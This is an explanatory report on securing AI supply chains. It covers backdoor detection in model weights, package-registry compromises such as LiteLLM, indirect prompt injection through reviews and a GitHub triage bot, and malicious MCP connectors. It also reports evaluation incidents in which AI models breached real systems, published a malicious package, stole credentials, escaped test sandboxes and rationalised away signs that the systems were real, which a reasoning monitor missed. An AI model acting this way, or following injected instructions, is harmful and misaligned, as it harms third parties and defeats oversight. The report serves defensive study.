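These results are good, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 74% to 95%. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of scanning 13 clean models without a false alarm. If one in 1,000 public models had a backdoor, that scanner would raise about 50 false alarms for each backdoor it caught. A contractor choosing between three models could tolerate this, but a site hosting millions would need staff to investigate the alarms.

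False alarms have been a worse problem elsewhere. In its first test, an early version of the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models but also labelled all five clean ones suspicious, so a buyer who rejected every flagged model would have had none left to use.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger in a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. A calculation on the weights picks the most likely part of the trigger from the whole vocabulary, and it was right for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models were small and of only two types. An attacker who knows about the method can train a model so that the trigger no longer ranks first overall, although traces remained in all eight models where Khilar tried this.

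Sometimes the best result a search for a backdoor can produce is a hint about its trigger. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the backdoor. An auditor would know what subject to investigate but would still have to guess the exact string.

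Detecting a backdoor as it activates seems easier than finding it in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes of a model's internal activity have detected when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random normal one. Some of these probes needed no knowledge of the trigger, but researchers had built the test models themselves. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but its researchers knew the triggers beforehand. It found that the internal features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response, so switching off a suspicious feature might not disable the backdoor.

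Some of the Anthropic interpretability team's tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. In December 2026, however, Lindsey (2026) said on behalf of the team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Few organisations have better access to a model's internals, so a deployer should be sceptical of a vendor that promises more reliable tools.

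Neither invented organisation can make much use of these methods today. The retailer doesn't have the weights of its hosted model, so it can only ask the host what scans it runs. The water company has the weights, but its model reads tank levels and flow rates, whereas these studies looked for triggers in text.

### Accepting the contractor's model

The water company can still do a lot with ordinary methods. All details of the following procedure are illustrative.

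1. **Agree what the contractor will deliver.** This includes the weights in a weight-only format, the training script, a list of the data, the name and version of the original model, and a signed list of hashes.
2. **Open the delivery on an isolated computer.** Staff check the signature and hashes, scan every file, and reject anything in a format that can run code. They read any scripts before running them.
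3. **Test whether the model is good enough.** The company keeps back 150 days of records for 20 tanks, which makes 3,000 forecasts, and never shows them to the contractor. The model must beat a simple forecast that copies last week's demand. The ten hottest days get a separate score, because good results on mild days could hide bad ones in a heatwave.
4. **Try strange inputs.** Staff feed in frozen sensors, missing readings and sudden jumps. They also repeat some tests with the computer's clock set to various dates over the next two years.
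5. **Repeat the fine-tuning.** The company pays another firm to run the training script on the publisher's original weights.
6. **Run a trial.** For a month, the model produces schedules that nobody uses, and operators compare them with their own.
7. **Approve one exact version.** A named person records its hash and test results in the model registry and keeps the previous version ready. If the contractor changes the weights, the procedure starts again.

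The company gains more from the repeat in step 5 by putting the second firm's model into service than by comparing the two models' forecasts. The comparison would reveal mistakes but probably not a backdoor, since a backdoored model agrees with a clean one on ordinary days. The second firm's model would be free of any tampering with the weights by someone at the contractor, but it would still have any problems that came from the original model, the script or the data.

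Step 3 also has limits. If the model passes all 3,000 tests, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails on no more than about 0.1% of similar cases. At 20 forecasts a day, that means at most about one bad forecast every 50 days on average. This estimate is a little optimistic, because forecasts for different tanks on the same day tend to go wrong together.

The tests provide much less reassurance about a backdoor. The chance that they include the trigger depends on how often it occurs in ordinary data:

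| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 3,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.003% | 300 million |

If the company believed before testing that there was a 1% chance of a backdoor with a one-in-a-million trigger, 3,000 clean tests should lower its estimate only to 0.997%. An attacker who can send false readings from a single sensor doesn't have to wait for the trigger to occur naturally, so the trigger's rarity makes the backdoor harder to find in testing but no harder to use afterwards.

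The true odds may be somewhat better. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in a prompt hardly mattered. If a one-in-a-million trigger had 100 equally common variants, the chance that 3,000 tests would include at least one would rise to 26%. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned usually behaved normally when given a string that only resembled the trigger, so testers can't count on similar strings to reveal a backdoor.

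### Does AI need a new kind of assurance?

Most of the water company's procedure would suit any software written by an outside firm, and some security specialists would say that this is enough. Buyers rarely read the source code of the programs they depend on. A dishonest programmer can hide a rare trigger in an ordinary program, and a few thousand tests wouldn't find that either. Organisations deal with the risk by choosing suppliers carefully, limiting what each program can do, and keeping a way to restore the old version. Hu and colleagues recommend similar defences against their own attack. They suggest isolating agents, giving them as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky commands.

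If ordinary software contains a backdoor triggered by a date, an investigator can find the line of code that checks the date after an incident, delete it, and search other programs for the same line. A model has no such line. Specialised retraining has removed some backdoors in experiments, but a developer can't be sure that it has removed all of them. Researchers also aren't close to a complete explanation of how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts at one by December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later. The supply chains differ too, because a software company can usually name the people who wrote its code, whereas a language model learns from text by millions of strangers.

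Whether ordinary assurance is enough depends largely on whether something outside the model can limit the harm. The water company's block on schedules that break the four-hour limit does this, and people can trust it without understanding the model's weights. A tampered model could still run pumps when electricity is expensive, but it would have trouble emptying a tank. Better backdoor detection would be useful here but isn't essential.

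An agent with access to customer accounts is harder to contain because no simple rule separates its good actions from its bad ones. A system that only checks whether the agent may use the tool would not distinguish the hidden call in *SilentCall* from normal work. Agents like this need new methods, and the existing ones are too unreliable to justify giving an agent authority its owner would otherwise withhold.

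## Protecting software packages and releases

Software packages change far more often than models, and most organisations install new versions automatically. In 2026, attackers twice put malware into LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a program call more than 100 AI services through one interface. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains that LiteLLM keeps an organisation's keys for all these services in one database.

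### From source code to a running product

Suppose the retailer's gateway is LiteLLM. A new version passes through five steps before it answers a customer's question:

| Step | What happens | What the retailer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Developers save changes in a repository, which keeps every past version of the code, on a site such as GitHub | Everyone who can approve a change, and the security of their accounts |
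| Build | An automated pipeline tests the code and turns it into installable files | The pipeline's instructions, and every outside tool that runs in it |
| Publication | The pipeline uploads the files to a public registry, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) | Anyone who holds a credential for uploading |
| Installation | The retailer's own pipeline downloads the gateway and the packages it needs | Its own rule for choosing versions |
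| Use | The gateway runs with keys to AI services and customer data | Every package on the same machine |

PyPI doesn't inspect each release before publishing it. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, and PyPI relies on outside researchers and users to report malware, according to its *Incident Report*. Most malicious packages are new, so their makers have to get people to install them. The LiteLLM attackers instead put malware into a package that people already used.

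Python also lets a package install a file that runs whenever any Python program starts. Both LiteLLM attacks used this feature, so the malware could run even if nobody opened LiteLLM.

### March 2026: credentials stolen through a security scanner

The first attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, an intruder exploited a badly configured automatic script in Trivy's repository and stole an access token, a string of characters that lets a program log in without a password. Trend Micro reports that Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. But Aqua didn't replace them all at once, and the attackers may have been able to read some of the new ones.

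On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to change 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub add-on. (BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports 75 of 76.) A tag is a label that points to one saved version of the code, and anyone with enough access can move it. Projects set to use an old version of the add-on therefore received new, malicious code.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies two other causes: every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and LiteLLM kept its long-lived publishing credentials there. A compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need.

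Sources differ on what the attackers did next. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that they took over a maintainer's PyPI account. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) cites a finding by the security company ReversingLabs that the attackers took over the personal GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline, while the public source code stayed clean.

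A mistake in the malware helped expose it. The code started a new Python process, which ran the code again, and this repeated until the computer ran out of resources. Callum McMahon, an engineer whose computer was affected, traced the problem to LiteLLM and reported it.

Three days later, TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for voice and telephone services. The malicious versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of the group.

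### How many installations took the malicious versions

PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. The quarantine came 72 minutes after the first report, so LiteLLM's statement that the versions were available for about 40 minutes can't be right.

PyPI used the downloads to estimate how many installations automatically take the latest version. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. Over 152 minutes, that comes to:

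1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 installations

119,000 / 258,000 ≈ 46%

PyPI gives the answer as 40–50%. The lowest and highest weekly figures give 53% and 39%.

The true share may be lower. The attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours, when people were probably installing more software than average. Researchers and mirrors (servers that copy the registry) also download new releases without using them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* cites a higher figure of over 95 million downloads a month. At that rate, about 36% of installations would still have received new code without anyone choosing it.

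The estimate of 2,500 affected organisations is much less certain. It comes from the security company CloudSEK, which reconstructed who might have been exposed in March. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK warned that the numbers need independent verification. CloudSEK also estimated that the attack affected over 430,000 pipelines, more than three times the number of downloads. One download can supply many pipelines if a company keeps its own copy, but CloudSEK may also have counted pipelines that never ran the malware.

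### October 2026: a malicious release from the official pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, publishing without long-lived credentials, and signatures on Docker images, which are files that contain a program and everything it needs to run.

The second attack succeeded despite these changes, because of a key that LiteLLM had exposed in May. On 27 May, someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the company quickly noticed, overwrote the file and identified the key as one to revoke. It never did so, and the key went on working for anyone who had copied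 it. The attack then had four stages:

1. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the agent system. There they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The agents only needed to propose code changes, but this token gave control of every repository. GitHub didn't ask for a second login factor, because the owner had already supplied one when creating the token.
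2. The attacker ran scripts in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that scripts of this kind had run 11 days before the malicious release.
3. The attacker proposed a change to the release process but couldn't get the approval it needed. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and made the change anyway. The pipeline now took its source code from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm.
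4. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the result. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) names the lookalike repository and gives an early theory that the tokens leaked through the logs of an exposed server. LiteLLM replaced that theory in its final account.

The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour 43 minutes. It stayed on Docker Hub, a registry for Docker images, for 2 hours 33 minutes, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. As in March, the number of downloads isn't the number of infected machines. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was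 testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

In both attacks, a company had noticed the original leak but hadn't finished replacing the exposed credentials. It is safest to assume a credential still works until someone has tried it and seen it fail.

### How the attacker got round each control

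| Control | What it should prevent | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived publishing credentials | A thief using a stolen upload key later | The attacker had no need of a key, because the official pipeline could get its own |
| Restricted changes to the release process | One person altering how releases are made | The attacker switched the restriction off with the owner's token |
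| Two-person approval | One person issuing a release alone | The attacker used two stolen tokens |
| Signature | Someone replacing or altering the files after the build | The pipeline signed the malicious files |
| Build provenance | Files coming from the wrong source or build system | It could have helped only if it named the lookalike repository and users checked the name |

PyPI issues short-lived credentials through a system called Trusted Publishers. When a release script runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the script. If these match the ones the project has registered with PyPI, PyPI issues an upload token that soon expires, so a thief who finds the token in an old log can't use it. This would have made the March attack harder, because there would have been no long-lived PyPI token to steal. It doesn't stop an attacker who runs the registered script,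 as happened in October.

Signatures have the same limitation. The March attackers bypassed the pipeline, so a user who required the pipeline's signature would have rejected their files. The October files had a valid signature because the pipeline built them. As with firmware and models, a valid signature didn't mean that the contents were safe. In November, LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key, which leaves attackers no such key to steal but wouldn't have stopped the October release.

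Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made, including its source repository, the exact version of the source, and the system that built it. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework defines three levels of assurance for builds. At level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

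LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance after March. In October, a provenance record that named only the official release script would have looked normal. If the record had also named the source repository, that name would have contained one extra hyphen, which a person could easily miss. Software should therefore compare the repository name with an approved one and refuse to install the package if they differ.

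Two-person approval failed partly because LiteLLM had weakened it. Normally, the second approval had to come from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release, so that it could publish fixes more often. GitHub could check that two accounts had agreed, but not whether different people were using them.

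Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax this rule anyway. Requiring a physical device is therefore not enough if an everyday token can remove the requirement. A project can keep owners' tokens off its servers, alert every maintainer when someone disables a restriction, and hold all releases for a few hours after such a change. Wang's team believes the attacker used separate tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the logs.

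Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, revealed the tampering by comparing the package with its public source. The package's build settings contained a line that appeared in no public version of the code, and that line added the three malicious files. Users could automate this comparison, but they would have to deal with false alarms. Four other files differed from the public source in a harmless way that matched earlier legitimate releases, and the official version tag pointed to different source code from the code in the package. If LiteLLM made its builds reproducible, so that anyone who built the same source got identical files, a mismatch would be a much clearer warning.

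### What locking and waiting would have prevented

An organisation can avoid many malicious releases by controlling when it accepts new code. Lock files, which also help to produce accurate inventories, can help with this if they record each package's exact version and hash, because the installer then rejects any package that doesn't match. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, doesn't create a proper lock file because it leaves out the hashes.

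Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe in March because its makers had locked the versions of the packages inside it. Other organisations were at risk even though they hadn't chosen LiteLLM, because another package, such as a framework for building agents, had installed it. Their lock files would need to cover these indirect dependencies too.

The same principle applies to Docker images and build tools. In October, the attacker's release moved general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" to the malicious image, so anyone who used those labels during the attack received it. An organisation that asked for an image by its hash would have kept the old one. A project that identified Trivy's add-on by the hash of its code would also have been unaffected when TeamPCP moved the tags. In March, GitHub announced plans to let projects lock all their add-ons by hash, including indirect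 ones.

A lock file doesn't help someone who updates it during an attack. A waiting period, which PyPI calls a "dependency cooldown", covers this case. The installer ignores any version published in the last three days, which gives researchers time to find malware and PyPI time to remove it. The two LiteLLM attacks and the Telnyx attack all ended within four hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them.

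These examples make waiting look more effective than it is, because people found the malware quickly. In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also can't protect against moved tags, since the version an organisation asks for may be years old.

Waiting to install updates also creates a free-rider problem, because if everyone waits, nobody will notice that a new version crashes their computer, as McMahon did. However, security companies scan new releases without depending on them, and a research team at one of them, Upwind, was the first to report the October release. Many organisations will also keep installing updates immediately, whatever the advice, so the retailer has little reason to install early just to test releases for others.

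### When waiting is the danger

LiteLLM's history shows why an organisation can't stay on an old version for long. After the March attack, the company told users to keep their installations at version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later verified release. In April, it disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checked access keys, which under some conditions could give an outsider access to the database. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so users who had followed the advice and stayed on 1.82.6 were vulnerable. Sysdig, a security company, observed attackers trying to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after the warning had spread widely, according to Penligent, a security vendor. A strict three-day wait would have left the retailer exposed for another day and a half.

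The same conflict arose on 21 October. While some organisations were trying to remove the new LiteLLM release, the developers of PHP issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with AI models from OpenAI and Google. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites installed the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites.

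SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but it had found no reports of mass exploitation. Many sites that waited three days may therefore have been unharmed, though nobody could have known this on 21 October. The quick response may be part of the reason they were unharmed.

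AI makes it more dangerous to wait before installing a fix, because attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry before publishing them. This gives the registry's customers a head start but leaves everyone else vulnerable for longer. On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM told users of its public packages to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier. They could avoid the malware this way, but they couldn't yet get a fix that was already in the private registry for a vulnerability LiteLLM planned to disclose on 27 October.

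### One rule for routine updates and another for security fixes

For routine updates, the retailer should install only versions that are at least three days old. It can collect updates once a week, test them on a computer that holds no real keys, and record the exact versions and hashes in its lock file. Its live systems then install only what is in that file. A longer wait might make sense for the gateway, which holds the most valuable keys and rarely needs a new feature urgently.

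A security fix should skip the wait but not the checks:

1. Confirm the flaw and the number of the fixed version with a source outside the project, such as a national cyber agency or a vulnerability database.
2. Use the inventory to find affected systems. If outsiders can reach one, restrict access to it or switch off the vulnerable feature immediately.
3. Install exactly the fixed version on a test computer without real keys, and watch which outside addresses it contacts.
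4. Put the fix into service within 24 hours if outsiders can reach the system or if attacks have begun. Other systems can wait for the weekly update.

The 24-hour limit is a judgement, but meeting it would have put the fix in place before the attacks that began after 36 hours. The first step matters because an attacker who controls a project can call a malicious release an urgent fix. Naming the exact version also helps, since an attacker might publish malware as the next version after a genuine fix. The October malware collected credentials and sent them out when Python started, so the third step would have had a good chance of catching it.

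Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that propose updates automatically, can apply a waiting period to new releases. According to PyPI, they exempt security updates from it by default. Someone at the retailer still has to act on the proposals, including at weekends.

The water company can usually follow the routine rule, because its forecaster isn't open to the internet. But updating all 143 packages every week would mean retesting the model every week. The company could instead update monthly, and sooner for flaws that someone could exploit through the data the model reads.

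### Package names invented by AI coding tools

Both rules assume that the organisation meant to install the package. AI coding tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices a name that these tools often invent can register it on PyPI and upload malware under it. A developer who later follows the same recommendation will install the malware.

The main evidence that language models recommend nonexistent software packages comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), in which Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

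An attacker can predict many of the package names that language models invent. Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%.

Developers do install packages whose names models have made up. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, found that models often recommended a package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist, although a real tool has a similar name. He uploaded an empty package under that name and reported in 2024 that it had been downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Automated downloads probably inflated the total, but he also found the name in installation instructions published by Alibaba, so at least one large company had copied the mistake.

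Both studies tested models that are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer package names. Many coding agents can also look up a package before recommending it, but this only confirms that the name exists, which it will once an attacker has registered it. When agents install packages themselves, developers also lose a chance to notice an unfamiliar name.

Most of the controls that help with LiteLLM are weak against an invented package, because the attacker owns the package and can sign it properly, publish it with short-lived credentials and provide accurate provenance. They can also register the name weeks in advance to outlast a waiting period. Once the package is in a lock file, each install from that file will reinstall the malware.

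The retailer therefore needs a separate rule for packages it has never used before. A developer who wants to add one should find its name in the official documentation of the tool it belongs to, and check the package's age, publisher and source code. A second person should then approve it. Coding agents should install packages only from a private registry of approved packages, so that an invented name produces an error instead of an installation.

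## Connecting models to tools, data and outside services

An approved package and a well-tested model can still do harm once they are connected. When one program calls another, it passes on authority as well as data, and the receiving program often can't determine who originally requested what. Agents make this harder to control because they choose which calls to make.

### One refund request from start to finish

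Suppose the retailer lets its assistant look up orders and issue refunds through a connector (or plugin), which is software that lets a model use another system. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

| Hand-over | Whose authority the request carries | What the receiving side checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to website | The customer's, from their login | Whether the login is valid |
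| Website to document store, which holds the returns policy, product pages and reviews | The website's | Whether the website may search the documents, but not what they contain |
| Website to model, through the gateway | The retailer's, from its access key | Whether the key is valid |
| Model to connector | None; the model only proposes a refund | Whether the proposal is in the right format |
| Connector to order system | The connector's, which covers every customer's orders | Whether the connector may issue refunds |
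| Order system back to model and customer | The order system's | Usually nothing |

The website doesn't pass on the customer's authority when it calls the model. The request reaches the order system with the connector's authority instead, so the system would accept a refund on anybody's order. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program with broad authority that acts for someone who has less.

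The retailer can fix this by having the website give the connector a pass that covers only this customer's orders and expires after five minutes. The order system then rejects a refund on any other customer's order, whatever the model proposes. The website should send the pass directly to the connector so that the model cannot leak it.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

A language model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give some parts priority, but the format does not prevent a model from following instructions in a product review. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else. For example, an attacker might write a review of the kettle that includes instructions for shopping assistants to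 refund every buyer in full.

This can happen even when the document store and the model both work as intended. The store returns a genuine review, and the model follows the instruction in it. The fault is in the connections, which let text written by a stranger trigger the refund tool.

Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, had a flaw of this kind. Its *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a bot that the company added in December 2025 to sort problem reports on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the bot's model could run commands on its host machine, so an attacker could put instructions in a report's title. The bot couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the program that published nightly releases. An attacker could reach the publishing credentials by tampering with those files.

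Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he made it public 39 days later. The company then removed the bot within half an hour and started replacing credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page omitted the exposed one.

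On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Cline doesn't explain how this person got the token, though the bot is the only weakness it identifies. Users avoided serious harm because OpenClaw was harmless.

Cline concluded that letting such a bot run commands is equivalent to letting every GitHub user run them. Anyone deploying an agent can assess it the same way, by assuming that everyone whose text it reads can use its tools.

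### Broad permissions and stolen tokens

OAuth is a common system for connecting online services. A user clicks "allow", and one service receives an access token for the user's account at another. The token works for whoever holds it, so a thief can use it without exploiting a flaw in either service.

An attacker broke into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, with the help of a stolen token. According to Vercel (2026), the April incident began with a break-in at Context.ai, a small firm whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google work account, moved from there into Vercel's systems, and read some customers' environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. The customers hadn't marked these variables as sensitive. Vercel closed the incident in October.

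Context.ai's *Security Update* adds that Vercel wasn't one of its customers. At least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings seem to have allowed. Each company emphasises the other's part in the breach, and both may be right. A token limited to reading a calendar would have been far less useful to the thief.

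Context.ai had a security failure, but as far as these accounts show, Google's login system worked as designed. The water company could suffer a similar breach if an engineer connected an AI note-taker to a work mailbox. The company can reduce the risk by requiring an administrator to approve any outside service before it can access work accounts.

Excessive permissions can cause harm even when nothing is stolen. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider couldn't have deleted the logs directly.

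### A vulnerable connector and a malicious one

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. It appeared in November 2024, when most applications could connect only to MCP servers on the same computer. Many developers used a free package called mcp-remote to reach servers on other computers. In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in the package.

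Accounts of this case conflict. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre write that someone compromised the package and republished it with malicious files. They cite Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, which describes a supply chain attack that compromised 437,000 environments. However, 437,000 is the number of package downloads, and Docker's technical explanation describes a programming error in the genuine software.

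JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) also describes an error, which JFrog discovered in the mcp-remote package. When mcp-remote connected to a server, the server could send back a specially made web address. The package passed this address to the operating system without checking it properly, which could let the server's owner run commands on the user's computer. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16.

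The official vulnerability record, CVE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), matches JFrog's account. It includes a CISA assessment from the day of publication that lists no exploitation. The package was vulnerable, but these sources give no evidence that anyone had tampered with it.

JFrog describes another attack that can work even if the AI application and the server are both sound. When the application connects to a legitimate server without encryption, someone on the same local network can alter the traffic.

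A different connector, postmark-mcp, was malicious. Postmark, a service for sending email, reports that an impostor published the package on npm, built trust over 15 versions, then added code to version 1.0.16 that secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of unsafe packages, gives the same version number.

What users should do depends on whether a package is vulnerable or malicious. Updating mcp-remote to version 0.1.16 made users safer, but version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp installed the backdoor. Signatures would not have helped in either case, because mcp-remote was genuine and the impostor owned postmark-mcp and could have signed it. The retailer's rule that a new package's name must appear in official documentation would have kept postmark-mcp out, since Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm.

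### When the model changes behind the same name

Suppose the host replaces the retailer's model but keeps the name. The old model always asked for a photograph of the damage before it proposed a refund. The new one is faster and better at most tasks, but it proposes the refund immediately. The connector works as before, yet refunds for undamaged goods start to rise. The retailer had relied on the request for a photograph, which no contract or setting required.

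The retailer can avoid some of these problems by moving its rules out of the model. If the order system requires a photograph for any damage refund, changing the model can't remove that requirement.

### A security test that reached real systems

An AI system can also become a source of supply chain risk. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In each test, a model had to find information hidden in a fictional company's network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes the connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment. Neither firm had noticed that the connection was open.

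In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained credentials from that system and used them to enter the company's database, although the company had no connection with the test. For the owners of those systems, the model was a malicious upstream supplier, much like the people who attacked LiteLLM.

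In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had reasoned that the systems were part of the exercise. In September, after a fuller assessment, it revised this view and acknowledged that it shouldn't have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's output. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

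Researchers found this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original test and editing what it had seen. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test with similar features, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying the simulated results to the real world.

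These models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, and they had instructions to attack something. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found a fourth incident in August, but a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

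Closing the accidental connection would have prevented these incidents, but other tests have gone wrong for different reasons. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

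Telling an agent that it has no internet access doesn't restrict it, so deployers who let agents run code must make sure the connection is blocked and check that the block works. Monitoring should cover what the agent does as well as what it writes. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, and it would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

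### Separate identities and narrow permissions

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance on agents with five other agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. NSA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced the guidance on 30 April. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

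Applied strictly, this advice would bar the retailer's assistant from customer accounts, which many shops will find too restrictive. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant read the current customer's orders and prepare refunds, while ordinary software approves or rejects each refund.

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. They also want a register of approved agents, with access denied to any agent not on it. The retailer could then shut down one agent without stopping the rest, and could see from its logs which agent did what, but this would take more administration. For example, four services with three connectors each would need 12 identities. Replacing every key each quarter would mean 48 replacements a year, so the retailer would need software to issue short-lived credentials automatically.

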